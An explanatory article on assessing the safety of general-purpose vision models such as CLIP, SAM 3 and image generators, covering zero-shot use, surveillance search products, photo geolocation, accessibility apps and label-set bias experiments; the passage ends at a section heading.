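# Safety assessment of general-purpose vision models used for tasks nobody foresaw

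## What a general-purpose vision model is and how it takes on a new task

A general-purpose vision model is trained on broad image or video data, and people can apply it to many visual tasks, including ones its developer never listed. Some researchers call it a vision foundation model. A user states the task with a typed phrase, an example image or a written instruction, and the model returns an answer with no further training. The answer may be a category, an outline around every matching object or a map of distances. One customer may use the model to sort holiday photographs while another uses it to look for cracks in railway rails. This makes safety assessment difficult, because nobody can test a use that nobody has thought of yet. OpenAI's 2021 audit of CLIP, an early model of this kind, described this difficulty.

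### One task, one dataset, one model

Vision systems used to do one job each. A team that wanted to find cracked rails gathered photographs of rails, paid people to mark each one as cracked or intact, trained a model on most of them and kept the rest as a test set. The share of test photographs the model got right was an estimate of how well it would do that job on rails photographed the same way.

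The best-known dataset of this older practice is ImageNet, with 1.28 million labelled training photographs in 1,000 categories. A model trained on ImageNet has outputs only for those categories. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021), the paper that introduced CLIP, gives an example of this rigidity. Researchers who wanted to test ImageNet models on video frames containing people had to pool the outputs for baseball player, bridegroom and scuba diver, because ImageNet has no "person" category.

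The practice helped with safety because the test matched the task, though only as closely as the test images resembled the images the model processed in use. Radford and colleagues cite a standard ImageNet model that made five times as many mistakes on photographs of the same kinds of object from other sources as on ImageNet's own test images.

Teams found that they could reuse a trained model's encoder, the part that turns an image into a list of numbers called an embedding. Training gives images with similar content embeddings that lie close together. A team with a new task can leave the encoder unchanged and train a small task-specific part, called a head, on top of it. Or it can fine-tune the model, which means continuing to train the whole model on the team's own data. Both routes save a great deal of work but still need labelled examples of the new task.

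### How CLIP classifies a picture with typed labels

CLIP removed the need for those examples. OpenAI trained it on 400 million images from the internet, each paired with its accompanying text. The model has two encoders, one for images and one for text. Both produce embeddings of the same length, so a picture and a sentence can be compared directly.

Training uses large batches of image-text pairs, and OpenAI used batches of 32,768. A batch of N pairs has N × N possible matches between an image and a text, of which N are real and N² − N are wrong. Training adjusts both encoders so that their outputs for the image and text in a real pair move closer together, and those in a wrong pair move apart. OpenAI had first tried training a model to predict the exact words of each caption, but that model learned to recognise ImageNet's categories about a twelfth as fast as one trained to match whole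 texts to images.

To give CLIP a new task, the user types a label set, the list of categories to choose among. Software puts each label into a short sentence such as "A photo of a {label}.", because single words were rare among the captions. This text is the prompt. The text encoder turns each sentence into an embedding, the image encoder does the same for the picture, and the label whose embedding lies closest to the picture's wins. A formula converts closeness into probabilities:

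p(k|x) = exp(s·cos(f(x), g(t_k))) / Σ_j exp(s·cos(f(x), g(t_j)))

Here x is the picture and t_k is the text of label k. The image encoder f and the text encoder g produce the embeddings f(x) and g(t_k). The cosine (cos) measures how nearly two embeddings point in the same direction, from −1 for opposite to 1 for identical. The scale s stretches small differences between cosines; CLIP learns it during training, and Radford and colleagues capped it at 100. The symbol exp is the exponential function, and Σ_j adds up the results over every label in the set so that the probabilities sum to one. Finally, p(k|x) is the probability that the formula assigns to label k, given the picture.

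Take a photograph of a rail with a fine crack, three labels and s = 100. The cosines in this table are invented.

| Label | Cosine | Scaled (s × cosine) | exp, relative to the top label | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cracked rail | 0.27 | 27 | 1.000 | 70.5% |
| intact rail | 0.26 | 26 | 0.368 | 25.9% |
| rail covered in leaves | 0.24 | 24 | 0.050 | 3.5% |

The answer is "cracked rail", and the confidence looks fairly high, though the winning cosine is only 0.01 above the next highest. When training began, s was about 14, and at that value the same cosines would give probabilities of 40%, 34% and 26%.

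Suppose someone then uploads a photograph of a dog by mistake, and the cosines come out at 0.15, 0.14 and 0.12. All three are much lower, as they should be. But the formula depends only on the differences between them, which have not changed, so it still gives "cracked rail" a probability of 70.5%. The formula doesn't allow for abstention, in which a system declines to answer and hands the case to a person, so someone has to add it.

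Typing a list of labels in effect creates a new classifier. The text encoder computes the numbers in the final layer from the words, whereas older classifiers learned them from labelled images. This takes moments, so a user can set up a classifier for any categories that can be described in English, whether or not anyone has tested the result.

### What CLIP could do, and what "zero-shot" means

Researchers call performance zero-shot when the model does a task without any training examples made for it. The best CLIP model classified 76.2% of ImageNet's test images correctly zero-shot. The previous zero-shot attempt, from 2017, reached 11.5%. CLIP's score equalled that of ResNet-50, a standard model trained on all 1.28 million of ImageNet's labelled photographs.

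Radford and colleagues compared zero-shot CLIP with a trained head on ResNet-50's encoder across 27 datasets, and CLIP did better on 16. It did badly at classifying satellite images, detecting tumours in lymph nodes, counting objects, recognising German traffic signs and judging the distance to the nearest car. The researchers also worked out how many labelled examples per category a head on CLIP's encoder would need to match zero-shot CLIP. The median was 5.4, but the number ranged from less than one to 184. A user with a new task cannot tell from the median where in that range the task will fall.

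On most datasets, a fully trained head on the same encoder beat the typed labels by 10 to 25 percentage points, so training data still helped a good deal, at least on the kind of image it came from. Fitting a head to ImageNet's training images raised accuracy on ImageNet by 9.2 points to 85.4%, but average accuracy on seven sets of natural photographs from other sources fell slightly. This is a point in favour of zero-shot use where conditions vary, and a warning that fitting a model to one set of images can improve the reported score without improving the service.

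A model tested "zero-shot" may still have met similar tasks in training. A set of 400 million captioned images, for example, presumably includes many labelled dogs. In *Are Image Generators Zero-Shot Perceivers?*, a test of image generators on vision tasks, Di, Wang and Xie (2026) use the term only for the procedure, in which the model is not fine-tuned or otherwise changed and is controlled only by a text prompt. They add that nobody outside the company can check what a commercial model's training data contained. A high zero-shot score may therefore reflect practice on very similar material, which would make it a poor guide to performance on a truly new task.

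### Phrases and example images: SAM 3

CLIP labels a picture as a whole and does not show where an object is or how many there are. SAM 3, which Meta released in November 2025, does segmentation: it takes a short phrase such as "yellow school bus" and outlines each one in the picture, accurate to the pixel. In video, it also follows each object from frame to frame. Users can draw a box around one example instead of typing, or add boxes around wrong results to exclude them.

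*SAM 3* (Carion, Gustafson and colleagues, 2025) describes a model in which one part estimates whether the concept is present in the picture at all. Another part proposes regions and, assuming the concept is present, estimates how well each region matches it. Each region's final score is the product of the two estimates. If the presence score is 0.9 and a region's score is 0.8, the result is 0.72; with a presence score of 0.5, the result for the same region falls to 0.40. The researchers counted only results above 0.5, to imitate how people would use the model in practice.

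Meta trained it on images with 4 million distinct concept labels and 52 million outlines, which people and other AI models checked. The set includes many phrases for things that are absent from the picture but plausible in it. These phrases help a model recognize when something is absent, which it can be poor at even if it outlines objects well. In a series of smaller training runs, adding 30 such phrases per image raised the score for judging whether a concept was present from 0.44 to 0.68, where 1 is perfect, but hardly changed the quality of the outlines.

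On Meta's own benchmark, which combines both abilities in one score out of 100, SAM 3 scored 54.1, compared with 24.6 for the strongest earlier model and 72.8 for human annotators. SAM 3 was weaker on RF100-VL, a collection of datasets that includes specialised fields. It scored 15.2 there from the category names alone and 36.5 after fine-tuning on ten examples. Grounding DINO, an older detector, scored slightly higher before fine-tuning, at 15.7. Carion and colleagues limit the prompt to simple noun phrases. On its own, the model does not handle long descriptions or questions that require reasoning.

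### Chat models that accept images

Chat models can easily handle long descriptions. The user uploads a picture and writes a request in ordinary language, and the model replies in text, which may include the coordinates of boxes or outlines. Typically an image encoder turns the picture into a series of embeddings, and the language model processes these along with the words of the request. The user needs no label set and can ask for almost anything.

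The quality of the reply depends heavily on the task and the model. *Hard Vision, Easy Vision* (Rasheed, Kurpath and colleagues, 2026) tested six of the strongest chat models on 34 visual abilities in September 2026 and compared their scores with those of people, specialist models or, in some cases, earlier general models. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra beat the specialist model at object detection (89.1 to 78.4) and at segmentation (81.3 to 77.0), both of which were jobs for dedicated models a year or two earlier.

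Astra did less well on tasks that required an exact measurement. When it reconstructed a scene in three dimensions from several views, its error was 2.3 times the specialist's. It scored 75.2 at locating the joints of the human body, against the specialist's 83.6. Astra and the four other models with a reported score fell far short of the specialist at restoring damaged images. Rasheed and colleagues conclude that these models are better at interpreting a picture than at measuring or reproducing it, with larger gaps in some specialised fields such as pathology.

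The gap between chat models can be wider than the gap between a chat model and a specialist. On object detection, the six chat models scored from 31.1 to 89.1. All six accept the request and reply in the same fluent way, so a user who had tried only one or two pictures could easily miss the difference.

### Image and video generators

The third newer interface is an image or video generator. Companies built these to make pictures from descriptions, but a generator that can edit a photograph on request can also answer a vision task with an edited picture. For example, if it paints every skateboard yellow and everything else black, the result is a segmentation of the skateboards.

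In *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*, Wiedemer, Li and colleagues (2025) tried this with Veo 3, Google's video generator. They gave it a picture as the first frame and an instruction, then examined the eight-second video it produced. The study covers 18,384 videos, on tasks ranging from tracing edges and removing blur to solving mazes. For 62 tasks, they ran each request twelve times and judged the success rate themselves; for another seven, they measured performance numerically. They report that Google had not explicitly trained Veo 3 for the classic visual tasks, except for removing noise.

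Veo 3 clearly beat its predecessor, Veo 2. In mazes on a five-by-five grid, it succeeded 78% of the time, compared with 14% for Veo 2. It also outperformed Google's image editor Nano Banana at completing symmetrical patterns and at irregular mazes. It did worse than specialist models at edge detection, where it scored 0.77 against 0.90 for the best of them. At segmentation it remained behind SAM 2, the forerunner of SAM 3, although the test images were easy, with one to three large objects.

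Most of these figures are also on the high side, because they give the best of ten attempts, and often the best frame within the video. The researchers could pick these out because they had the right answers. Someone with a new task has no right answers to compare with, so the relevant figure is the result of a single attempt, which was generally lower.

Google next trained an image generator to give its answers in a form that software can read. *Image Generators are Generalist Vision Learners* (Gabeur, Long and colleagues, 2026) presents the resulting model, Vision Banana, which appeared in April 2026. Google made it by further training the image generator Nano Banana Pro on its usual data mixed with a small proportion of vision tasks. For segmentation, the prompt assigns a colour to each category, and software then recovers the mask by finding the pixels nearest to that colour. For depth,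 the colours represent distances according to a fixed, reversible scheme. People who compared Vision Banana's ordinary pictures with those of the original generator preferred each about half the time, so the extra training had done little to reduce their quality.

GenCeption, from July 2026, applies the idea to video. *Video Generation Models are General-Purpose Vision Learners* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how the team fine-tuned WAN 2.1, an openly available video generator, to produce its answer in one step instead of the usual fifty. Most of the training material consisted of 7,500 synthetic videos of people, for which the rendering software supplied exact distances and outlines. The model also worked on real footage and on animals, although the synthetic videos contained no animals. For depth estimation, the team used about 8,000 videos in total, while the makers of the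 leading specialist model used about 3 million.

The figures below come from Gabeur and colleagues and Wang and colleagues. Higher is better except where the table gives an error.

| Model and task | Its score | A rival it beat | A specialist that did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision Banana: category of every pixel in street scenes | 69.9 | SAM 3, 65.2 | SegMan-L, 84.2 |
| Vision Banana: outline of an object described in words | 73.8 | SAM 3 with a chat model, 73.4 | X-SAM, 83.8 |
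| Vision Banana with a chat model: every instance of a concept | 47.5 | OWLv2, 24.6 | SAM 3, 54.1 |
| GenCeption: outline of a described object in video | 69.0 | ReferEverything, 60.3 | none in the comparison |
| GenCeption: depth in animated film (error) | 0.156 | Depth Anything 3, 0.201 | VGGT-Ω, 0.145 |
| GenCeption: rotation of the camera (error) | 0.485 | MapAnything, 2.383 | D4RT, 0.126 |

Vision Banana beat specialist models that had not trained on the benchmark's own images, but those that had were well ahead of it, by 14 points in street scenes. That is a large gap for anyone who has labelled images of their own streets and could train such a specialist. At estimating distances, Vision Banana narrowly beat the dedicated model Depth Anything 3, scoring 0.929 against 0.918 on a measure of accuracy averaged over four datasets.

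One of GenCeption's most quoted successes is locating human joints in three dimensions. The winning model was a separate version trained only for that task. When the researchers trained one model on all the tasks together, it performed far worse on joints and also worse on some other tasks. The achievements listed for a general model may therefore come from several sets of weights, of which a user receives only one.

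Di and colleagues tested generators without any such tuning, on 500 images from each of 11 benchmarks. The specialists generally scored higher on ordinary photographs, but the generators did better on unusual images. At outlining things in Japanese comics, for example, Google's Nano Banana 2 scored 55.4 and the best specialist scored 18.0. The generators also had their own kinds of failure. Sometimes they redrew the scene instead of marking it, or did not follow the instruction, and one model produced no usable masks. Redrawing is a troublesome failure because the outline can look perfect but not match the original image.

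More models of this type have appeared since July. *Iris-Z* (2026), from November, describes a generator that produces an image and its depth map together and performs four tasks with one set of weights. Its developers report, from their own experiments, that general image models overtake specialist models at geometry once they are large enough. *Open Vision Banana* (2026), from the same month, offers an open recipe for the approach. This would help outside assessors, because Vision Banana is not publicly available, and Di and colleagues could only quote its published scores.

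### The model and the system around it

All these scores were measured on a model in a particular setup. The model is the trained network, a fixed set of numbers that turns an input into an output. The system is the model plus everything people have put around it: the prompt and label set, the threshold for accepting a result, other models, the software that interprets the output, and the staff who act on it.

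Di and colleagues separate the generator from the software that reads its output by writing the result as ẑ = E(G(x, p)), where x is the picture, p the prompt, G the generator and E ordinary software that extracts the answer. To count objects, they prompted the generator to put a red dot on each one. The software then found the red areas, discarded those already present in the original (a stop sign, say), and counted the remaining shapes that were small and round enough to be dots. A wrong count may come from the generator omitting a dot or from the software rejecting one. The researchers used the same software for every generator so that differences in score would reflect differences between the generators.

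Changing the system around a model can matter as much as changing the model. On one benchmark of described objects in video, the same SAM 3 model scored 38.3 alone and 57.5 when the chat model Gemini 3.5 Flash handled the descriptions. It is also not always clear which component solved a task. The public version of Veo 3 uses a language model to rewrite each request, and Wiedemer and colleagues suspect that this language model, rather than the video generator, solved the Sudoku puzzles. For several other tasks, they gave the picture to a language model on its own and found that it could not reliably solve them.

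Testing the model alone therefore leaves part of the risk unexamined. The developer, who trains and releases the model, can usually test the network and perhaps a few typical setups. The deployer, who uses it for a particular task, chooses the rest of the system, often without having seen the training data.

### Error, hazard and harm

An error is an output that differs from the right answer to the task, so someone must first decide what the right answer is. If a user asks for "mirror", for example, it is unclear whether the outline should include the frame. Carion and colleagues allowed for such ambiguity by collecting three expert answers for each test phrase. In the edge-detection test, Veo 3 lost marks for tracing foliage and tyre profiles that were in the photographs but that the human annotators had not drawn.

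A hazard is a situation that could lead to harm, and harm is the injury, loss or wrong that somebody suffers. If the crack detector labels a cracked rail "intact", it has made an error. If the railway has stopped inspecting on foot and relies on the label, trains keep running over the crack, which is a hazard. If a train then derails and injures passengers, their injuries are harm. The same error would create a much smaller hazard if an inspector were due to walk the line that evening.

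How dangerous a model is depends on its use as well as its errors. A downstream task is one to which someone applies the model after its general training, such as finding cracks in photographs. A use is the task together with its setting, the people it affects and the consequences of an error. A missed crack, for example, matters little in a search tool for a museum's railway photographs. A correct output can also cause harm, as when a model identifies the right person in footage of a crowd for a stalker.

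## What people can now do without training data

Before models such as CLIP, anyone with a new vision task had to pay for labelled photographs to find out whether a computer could do it. A railway museum, for example, might want to find every photograph in its archive of a locomotive fitted with a snowplough. At invented but plausible prices, labelling 5,000 photographs at 20 cents each would cost $1,000, and an engineer to train and test the model would cost several thousand more, all for a search the museum would run once. A company could build the model and sell it to other museums, but only if enough of them wanted the same search. With a general-purpose vision model, a volunteer can type "locomotive with a snowplough" and look through the results the same afternoon.

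Running the model is cheap too. Jay Stanley, a policy analyst at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), cites a calculation by the technologist Simon Willison that Google's Gemini, a chat model that accepts images, could analyse all 68,000 pictures in his photo library for $1.68. Stanley puts the price of analysing video at roughly 10 cents an hour. At that rate, monitoring a camera that films day and night would cost about $880 a year.

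Users also need much less expertise. Network Optix builds CLIP into its video software, and according to Intel's *Rockets to Retail*, anyone from a receptionist to an administrator can use the system without technical training. That is probably true of typing a search, but judging whether the results are good takes more skill.

### Niche uses, including harmful ones

CLIP often did surprisingly well on a task without any data made for it, and users could define their own categories in plain words. *Evaluating CLIP*, the OpenAI audit by Agarwal, Krueger and colleagues (2021), predicted that this would make it easier for people to automate "bespoke, niche uses for which no well-tailored models or datasets exist", including some that would threaten privacy or help with surveillance.

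A user might arrive at an unforeseen task gradually. Someone sorts pictures into "dog", "cat" and "fish", sees that it works and adds "shark" and "haddock". This seems a small step, but telling a haddock from similar fish is much harder than telling a fish from a dog, and success at the easier task is weak evidence of success at the harder one. The same user could then add people's names as labels.

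The cost of training data was never a deliberate safeguard. It stopped museums as well as stalkers, and it did little to stop governments or large companies that wanted to watch people and could afford to build a model. Agarwal and colleagues' argument is therefore strongest for individuals, small organisations and one-off searches. However, a cheap tool may also work badly. CLIP was poor at counting and at satellite images, and an obscure task may be obscure partly because few pictures of it exist online. Agarwal and colleagues based their 2021 argument on experiments with the model, not on a survey of how people were using it.

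### Putting names to celebrities

One of those experiments tested whether CLIP could identify people. Agarwal and colleagues gave the model about 8,000 photographs from CelebA, a collection of celebrity pictures, with celebrities' names as the possible labels. They supplied no example photographs for the names, so CLIP could rely only on associations it had formed during its general training. The results for the best version of CLIP are below, alongside what random guessing would give.

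| Names in the label set | Correct first choice | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 59.2% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 43.3% | 0.1% |
| 2,000 | 42.2% | 0.05% |

The researchers acknowledge that dedicated face-recognition systems did better, but they were surprised that a model trained to match pictures with captions could identify faces at all. Doubling the list of candidate names from 1,000 to 2,000 lowered its accuracy by only about one percentage point.

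The figures are weak evidence of how well CLIP would identify an ordinary person, because celebrities appear in a great many captioned photographs. Agarwal and colleagues expected more powerful models to need fewer pictures of a person to learn the name. They pointed out that the best version of CLIP outscored three others, which got between 52.7% and 56.4% right among 100 names. But that comparison varied the model and not the number of pictures per person, so it supports the prediction only indirectly. CelebA also contains mostly lighter-skinned faces, and the researchers could not control for race, gender or age.

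The test was also easier than many real searches because the right name was always on the list. CLIP cannot abstain, so it would give someone who wasn't on the list one of the listed names, which could lead to a false accusation if the user were looking for a suspect. In an experiment with ordinary faces from the same audit, the choice of categories also affected who received insulting labels.

### Searching camera footage in plain words

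Security companies soon turned this kind of model into a product. In May 2024, Verkada, an American camera company, launched a search tool that lets customers describe a person or vehicle in their own words. Verkada's *Scaling Natural-Language Video Search* explains that the tool uses an open-source version of CLIP. The cameras save a cropped picture of each person or vehicle they detect, and Verkada stores an embedding of each crop. When a customer types "person wearing a green hat", the software looks for the stored embeddings closest to the phrase's embedding.

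The system supports more than 31,000 organisations and handles over 800 million embeddings a day, although customers make only thousands of these searches daily. Nearly all the people it processes will never be the subject of a search, but the embeddings are ready for later searches, including ones nobody had thought of at the time of filming.

Verkada claims "exceptional accuracy" without giving a figure. It says its software compares each search exactly with the stored embeddings, while many rival systems use a faster approximation. This helps the software find the closest pictures, but the closest picture to "person wearing a green hat" may still show a person in a green hood.

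Such a tool has many ordinary uses. In its launch announcement, Verkada suggests searching for a forklift driver in a factory, an ambulance outside a hospital or a person holding a baby in a newborn ward. Warehouse staff can avoid watching hours of footage to check whether a delivery arrived. On Flock Safety's product page, *Flock FreeForm*, a police operator in Elk Grove, California, says that finding a car could mean looking through 6,000 results, whereas the new search might return three. Flock Safety chose that testimonial, and the shorter list helps only if it includes the right car.

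Some suggested uses require more of the model than others. Verkada proposes searching for "person wearing helmet" to confirm that workers are following the rules, but a manager presumably wants to find the workers *without* helmets. Anyone missing from the results might be bareheaded or wearing a helmet that the model failed to recognise.

The Swedish camera maker Axis is more open about such limits. Axis' *Free-text search* (2026) describes a similar tool built on an open-source model with more than 2.5 billion parameters, which Axis tuned on surveillance images. The camera represents each moving object with one cropped still, so a search for someone running, falling or stealing can fail for lack of context. Searches for stationary objects mostly do not work, and searches that mention a park or a beach may fail because the crop may leave out the background. Axis also warns users against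 counting people or describing their emotions. These warnings are useful, but Axis gives no error rates, so customers can't tell how often the tool misses a person in a red sweater, which is the kind of search Axis recommends.

Newer products can monitor live video for a typed description as well as search recorded footage. The trade magazine Professional Security reports that the Japanese manufacturer i-PRO planned to sell cameras from June 2026 that do this on the device itself. An operator types "person lying down" and receives an alert when the camera detects one. The alert could bring help quickly to someone who has collapsed. Because the camera does the processing, the footage can stay on the customer's premises.

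False alarms matter more when a camera checks everyone who passes. Suppose 20,000 people walk past in a day, one of them fits the description, and the model wrongly matches 1% of the others. The operator receives about 200 false alerts and at most one correct one. The proportion would be similar for any equally rare event and any model with that error rate.

### Flock's search tool and its filters

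Flock Safety sells cameras and licence-plate readers to American police departments. Its FreeForm tool searches for people in footage from its video cameras, but not its plate readers. According to TechRadar's *Flock's AI search tool for police officers has been reverse engineered*, published in September 2026, WIRED's reporters reconstructed part of the software from the code it sends to officers' browsers. They found a free-form search box and an "AI-powered watch list" that lets police mark out part of a city and have the cameras look continuously for someone who fits a description, such as "person wearing scrubs". Flock warns users that the AI can make mistakes, but TechRadar reports that there is no real way to judge how inaccurate a result might be.

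404 Media's *How Cops Use Flock to Track People, Not Cars* reported in July 2026 that police departments had already used the search on people at least hundreds of times, with descriptions such as "person on skateboard". Some descriptions mentioned race or signs of political affiliation. Jalopnik's *Surprise, Surprise* quotes one from the same data that began "white woman wearing grey shirt", but also reports that Flock denies anyone can search by race, ethnicity, religion or nationality.

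In Flock's April blog post *Understanding Flock's Testing and Development Program*, Thomas (2026) says that searches for slurs or a person's name return nothing. If a search might touch on free speech, religion or assembly, the officer sees a warning, and a superior reviews the search if the officer goes ahead. But he also says that searches for a "Star of David" or a "Cross bumper sticker" should return no results, so it is unclear which searches Flock blocks and which it only flags. He reports a demonstration in which the filter blocked "Star of David" and allowed "Cowboy hat". This tested only the filter, so it doesn't show whether the people in the results were wearing cowboy hats.

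A filter like this checks the words in a search, so the people who write it have to anticipate what someone might type. Axis blocks many of the same subjects as Flock, along with emotions and judgements such as "criminal". But a search for "person wearing scrubs" contains no forbidden word and would pick out hospital staff on their way to work. "White" is even harder to filter because it describes vans as well as people.

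Companies also reassure the public that these tools do not use facial recognition. Axis adds that nobody can use its embeddings to identify a person, because they are only good for comparison with other embeddings. But in the CelebA experiment, CLIP identified people by comparing the embedding of a face with the embedding of a name. Axis uses a different model, and its tool may well be bad at this. Still, a filter may be what stops users from searching camera footage by name, rather than a limit of the model, and the company can change that filter.

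Flock announced further limits in August. Fortune's *Flock Safety says it will totally be better about not giving your* (2026) reported that the company would cut the standard storage period from 30 days to seven, with exceptions for evidence, and require officers to link each search to a case number. The software would also lock out users who behaved abnormally until someone had reviewed their activity. These measures should make it harder to stalk an ex-partner, but they don't stop an officer with a real case from acting on a wrong match.

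Flock is also testing a more ambitious product with some police forces. Engadget's *Flock is testing a new AI tool that tracks and identifies people* (2026) relays another WIRED report that officers can draw an area on a map and search it for people by physical description alone. The tool can also combine vehicle movements with police files and commercial records to find the name and address of a possible witness. Flock replied that the version it eventually sells may differ from the current one. Engadget quotes a police officer who called the witness-finding feature "slightly uncomfortable" but thought the police should use every tool available.

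Stanley points out that this technology is worrying both when it works badly and when it works well. Guards may stop checking a tool that is right most of the time, and its mistakes then harm innocent people. A tool that is nearly always right makes it practical to enforce almost any rule whose violation a camera can see. Better accuracy would solve the first problem but make the second worse. OpenAI excluded surveillance from CLIP's intended uses when it released the model, but a developer may have little control over a model once others can download it.

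### Working out where someone took a photograph

According to Agarwal and colleagues, CLIP could to some extent identify where a photo was taken. The user supplies a list of countries or cities as the labels. The useful clues are those a well-travelled person might notice, such as road markings, plants, roofs and the writing on signs. A chat model can combine clues, such as a shop's name and the shape of a hill behind it.

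In 2023, researchers at Stanford University further trained a version of CLIP on street-level photographs whose locations were known. Their system, PIGEON, placed about 40% of its guesses within 25 kilometres of the right spot and beat a leading professional player of GeoGuessr, a game in which people guess locations from street views. PIGEON needed a large set of training photographs, but by the spring of 2025, users of OpenAI's o3 were uploading holiday pictures and restaurant menus to a chat model and asking where they came from, without any preparation.

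People can now use a general-purpose vision model to estimate where a photograph was taken. A journalist can check whether a picture said to show a bombed street in one country was taken in another. A family can find out where a grandparent posed for an unlabelled portrait. A stalker can try to find someone's home from a photograph taken from their balcony. An answer that is 25 kilometres off may be good enough for the journalist, less precise than the family hoped for and useless to the stalker, so the same accuracy figure has different implications for each use.

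People who post a photograph also have a harder time judging what it reveals. They may remove the location data that a phone stores with the file, but they cannot easily remove identifiable scenery, such as hills, from the picture. Many will not know which detail reveals the location, or that a model could recognise it.

### Animals, forests and small research projects

Scientists often have tasks that no company will build a model for. A biologist studying one species in one valley may leave cameras in the forest for months and collect hundreds of thousands of pictures, many of which show only leaves because wind triggered the camera. With SAM 3, she can type the name of the animal and get an outline of each one it finds. She can then concentrate on the pictures with animals in them, and the outlines may help her estimate the animals' size.

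The model's training data may include few or no pictures of her species. Stanley suggests that a model combining vision and language might recognise a zebra without having been trained on pictures of one, if it can use the knowledge that a zebra looks like a striped horse. The idea is appealing, but zebras are a poor test of it because the internet has so many photographs of them. SAM 3's results on specialised datasets suggest some caution. Its score more than doubled when Meta's researchers fine-tuned it on ten examples, so a biologist with an hour to spare would probably do well to label a few.

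DINO, a family of encoders from Meta, also reduces the number of labels researchers need. Meta trained these encoders on images without captions, so a user cannot type a request. Instead, a researcher uses the embeddings to group similar pictures or trains a small head on a modest number of labelled ones. Meta and the World Resources Institute, an environmental research organisation, used DINOv2 this way to map tree height around the world from satellite images. They trained the head on laser measurements made from aircraft over a much smaller area.

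Errors here mostly lead to wrong findings, and they can be hard to notice. If a model misses a third of the deer every year, the biologist's total will be too low but the trend may be right. If it misses more of them at night, and the deer become more active at night because tourists arrive, the count will fall even though the herd stays the same size. A biologist who checks a random sample of pictures from each season, by day and by night, has a good chance of noticing the problem. Checking samples is a normal part of her job, so she is more likely to catch errors than a busy receptionist using a search tool.

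### Describing the world to blind people

Be My Eyes is an app that connects blind people with sighted volunteers by video. In 2023 it added a chat model from OpenAI that describes photographs. A user can photograph a shelf and ask which tin contains tomatoes. They can also ask the model to read a letter, check a shirt for stains or identify the button that starts an unfamiliar washing machine.

No company could have gathered a labelled dataset for every question of this kind, because many come up only once, for one person. Older apps could read printed text or recognise banknotes, but they helped only with problems the developer had foreseen. Help with unforeseen problems is perhaps the clearest benefit of a model that accepts any task. Users also gain some privacy, since they no longer have to show a bank statement or a rash to a stranger, although they do have to send the picture to a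 company.

A blind user, however, cannot check the answer by looking at the photograph. Stanley cites researchers who found that models of this type can ignore part of a request or describe things that are not there. If the model mistakes tomatoes for peaches, the harm is minor. If it misreads the dose on a bottle of pills, the user could be seriously harmed, and the two answers may sound equally confident. The user can take a second photograph from another angle or call a volunteer, but has to suspect a problem first.

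The model should be compared not only with perfect sight but also with what its users would otherwise do, which for many questions is wait for help or go without an answer. A description that is right 95% of the time could be a great improvement for choosing a shirt but unacceptable for choosing a pill.

### What people lose along with the training data

A person can now get a working system by typing a phrase, but they then have no labelled photographs to set aside for a test. Testing becomes a separate job, to be done when the system already seems to work.

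Search results are a poor substitute for a test because they don't show which clips the model missed. Suppose 50 clips in a week of footage show a man in a green hat. The search returns 20 clips, of which 18 are right. To the user, this looks 90% accurate, but the search has found only 36% of the clips that show the man. Flock lets officers rate the relevance of their results, which can help the company reduce wrong matches, but officers can't rate clips that the search did not return. A labelled test set would include those clips, because people would have gone through the footage without the model's help.

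People who label thousands of photographs of rails also find problem cases, such as a crack full of snow, a scratch that looks like a crack or mud on the camera lens. A good labeller asks the engineer what to do about them. The team may then collect more photographs taken in snow or decide to send muddy pictures to an inspector. When a typed phrase replaces the labelled photographs, the model processes a muddy picture like any other, and the problem may go unnoticed until someone has to deal with the consequences.

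A team training a model on labelled images had to write down what it wanted so that it could answer the labellers' questions, such as how long a scratch must be to count as a crack, or whether a helmet counts if the worker is carrying it. Everybody could then measure the model against the written answers, and outsiders could disagree with them. A zero-shot user can also write such a document and make a test set, but the system will run without either.

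The older practice did not always work well. Labellers made mistakes, and teams tested models on pictures too similar to the training data. Stanley quotes someone in the surveillance industry who said companies had sold earlier video analytics "way beyond real-life performance". Even so, a customer could ask one of those companies for its test results and its definition of a helmet. A site manager who types "person wearing helmet" today has chosen a definition without writing it down, and would have to produce any test results personally.

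## How labels, wording and thresholds change the errors

A site manager who types "person wearing helmet" creates a classifier that the model's developer probably never tested, and its errors may differ from any the developer measured. Agarwal and colleagues call writing a label set "class design", and in 2021 they tested how much it affects who receives an insulting label.

### The FairFace experiment

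Agarwal and colleagues had CLIP sort 10,000 face photographs from FairFace, a collection labeled by race, gender and age. They used 21 labels, fourteen of which described men and women of FairFace's seven racial categories. Of the other seven, four were non-human ("animal", "gorilla", "chimpanzee" and "orangutan") and three related to crime ("thief", "criminal" and "suspicious person"). These seven labels were wrong for every picture, because every photograph showed a person and none showed a crime.

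CLIP placed 4.9% of the photographs in a non-human class. The rate was about 14% for images labelled Black and under 8% for every other group. It placed 16.5% of men and 9.8% of women in a crime-related class. The crime-related rate was highest for images labelled White (24.9%) and Indian (24.4%), compared with 16.4% for Black and 1.3% for East Asian. A test with only the non-human classes or only the crime-related ones would therefore have given a misleading picture of which groups the model treated worst.

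The difference between men and women may come partly from captions on the internet. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) examined a public dataset about as large as CLIP's training set. Almost all of the 59 crime words studied appeared more often in captions of men, and CLIP also associated them with men. But the correlation between the two biases was low, so caption counts would be poor predictors of how CLIP treats a particular word.

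Few people would include "gorilla" in a list of possible labels for a portrait, but a biologist with cameras in a forest might include it alongside "chimpanzee" and "antelope". Her cameras will also photograph rangers and villagers, whom the model could then label as gorillas. A shopkeeper who wants to catch thieves might include "suspicious person" on purpose.

### What one more label can do

CLIP did worst on young people, giving a non-human or crime-related label to 35.0% of the children aged 3 to 9. The label set included men and women but no children, so the researchers added "child" and ran the test again. The share fell from 35.0% to 4.3% for children aged 3 to 9, from 29.5% to 14.7% for people aged 10 to 19, and only from 16.3% to 15.0% for people in their twenties.

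Suppose CLIP compares a photograph of a boy with two labels, using the usual scale of 100, and someone then adds a third label.

| Label | Cosine | Probability with two labels | Probability with three labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| suspicious person | 0.235 | 62% | 16% |
| man | 0.230 | 38% | 10% |
| child | 0.250 | not offered | 74% |

The answer is now right, but the model has not changed. It still places the boy's photograph closer to "suspicious person" than to "man", and still gives the first label about 1.65 times the probability of the second. The answer changed only because the photograph is closer to "child" than to either of them. Adding "child" helps much less with a photograph of a 25-year-old man, which is presumably a poor match for that label.

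### When no label fits

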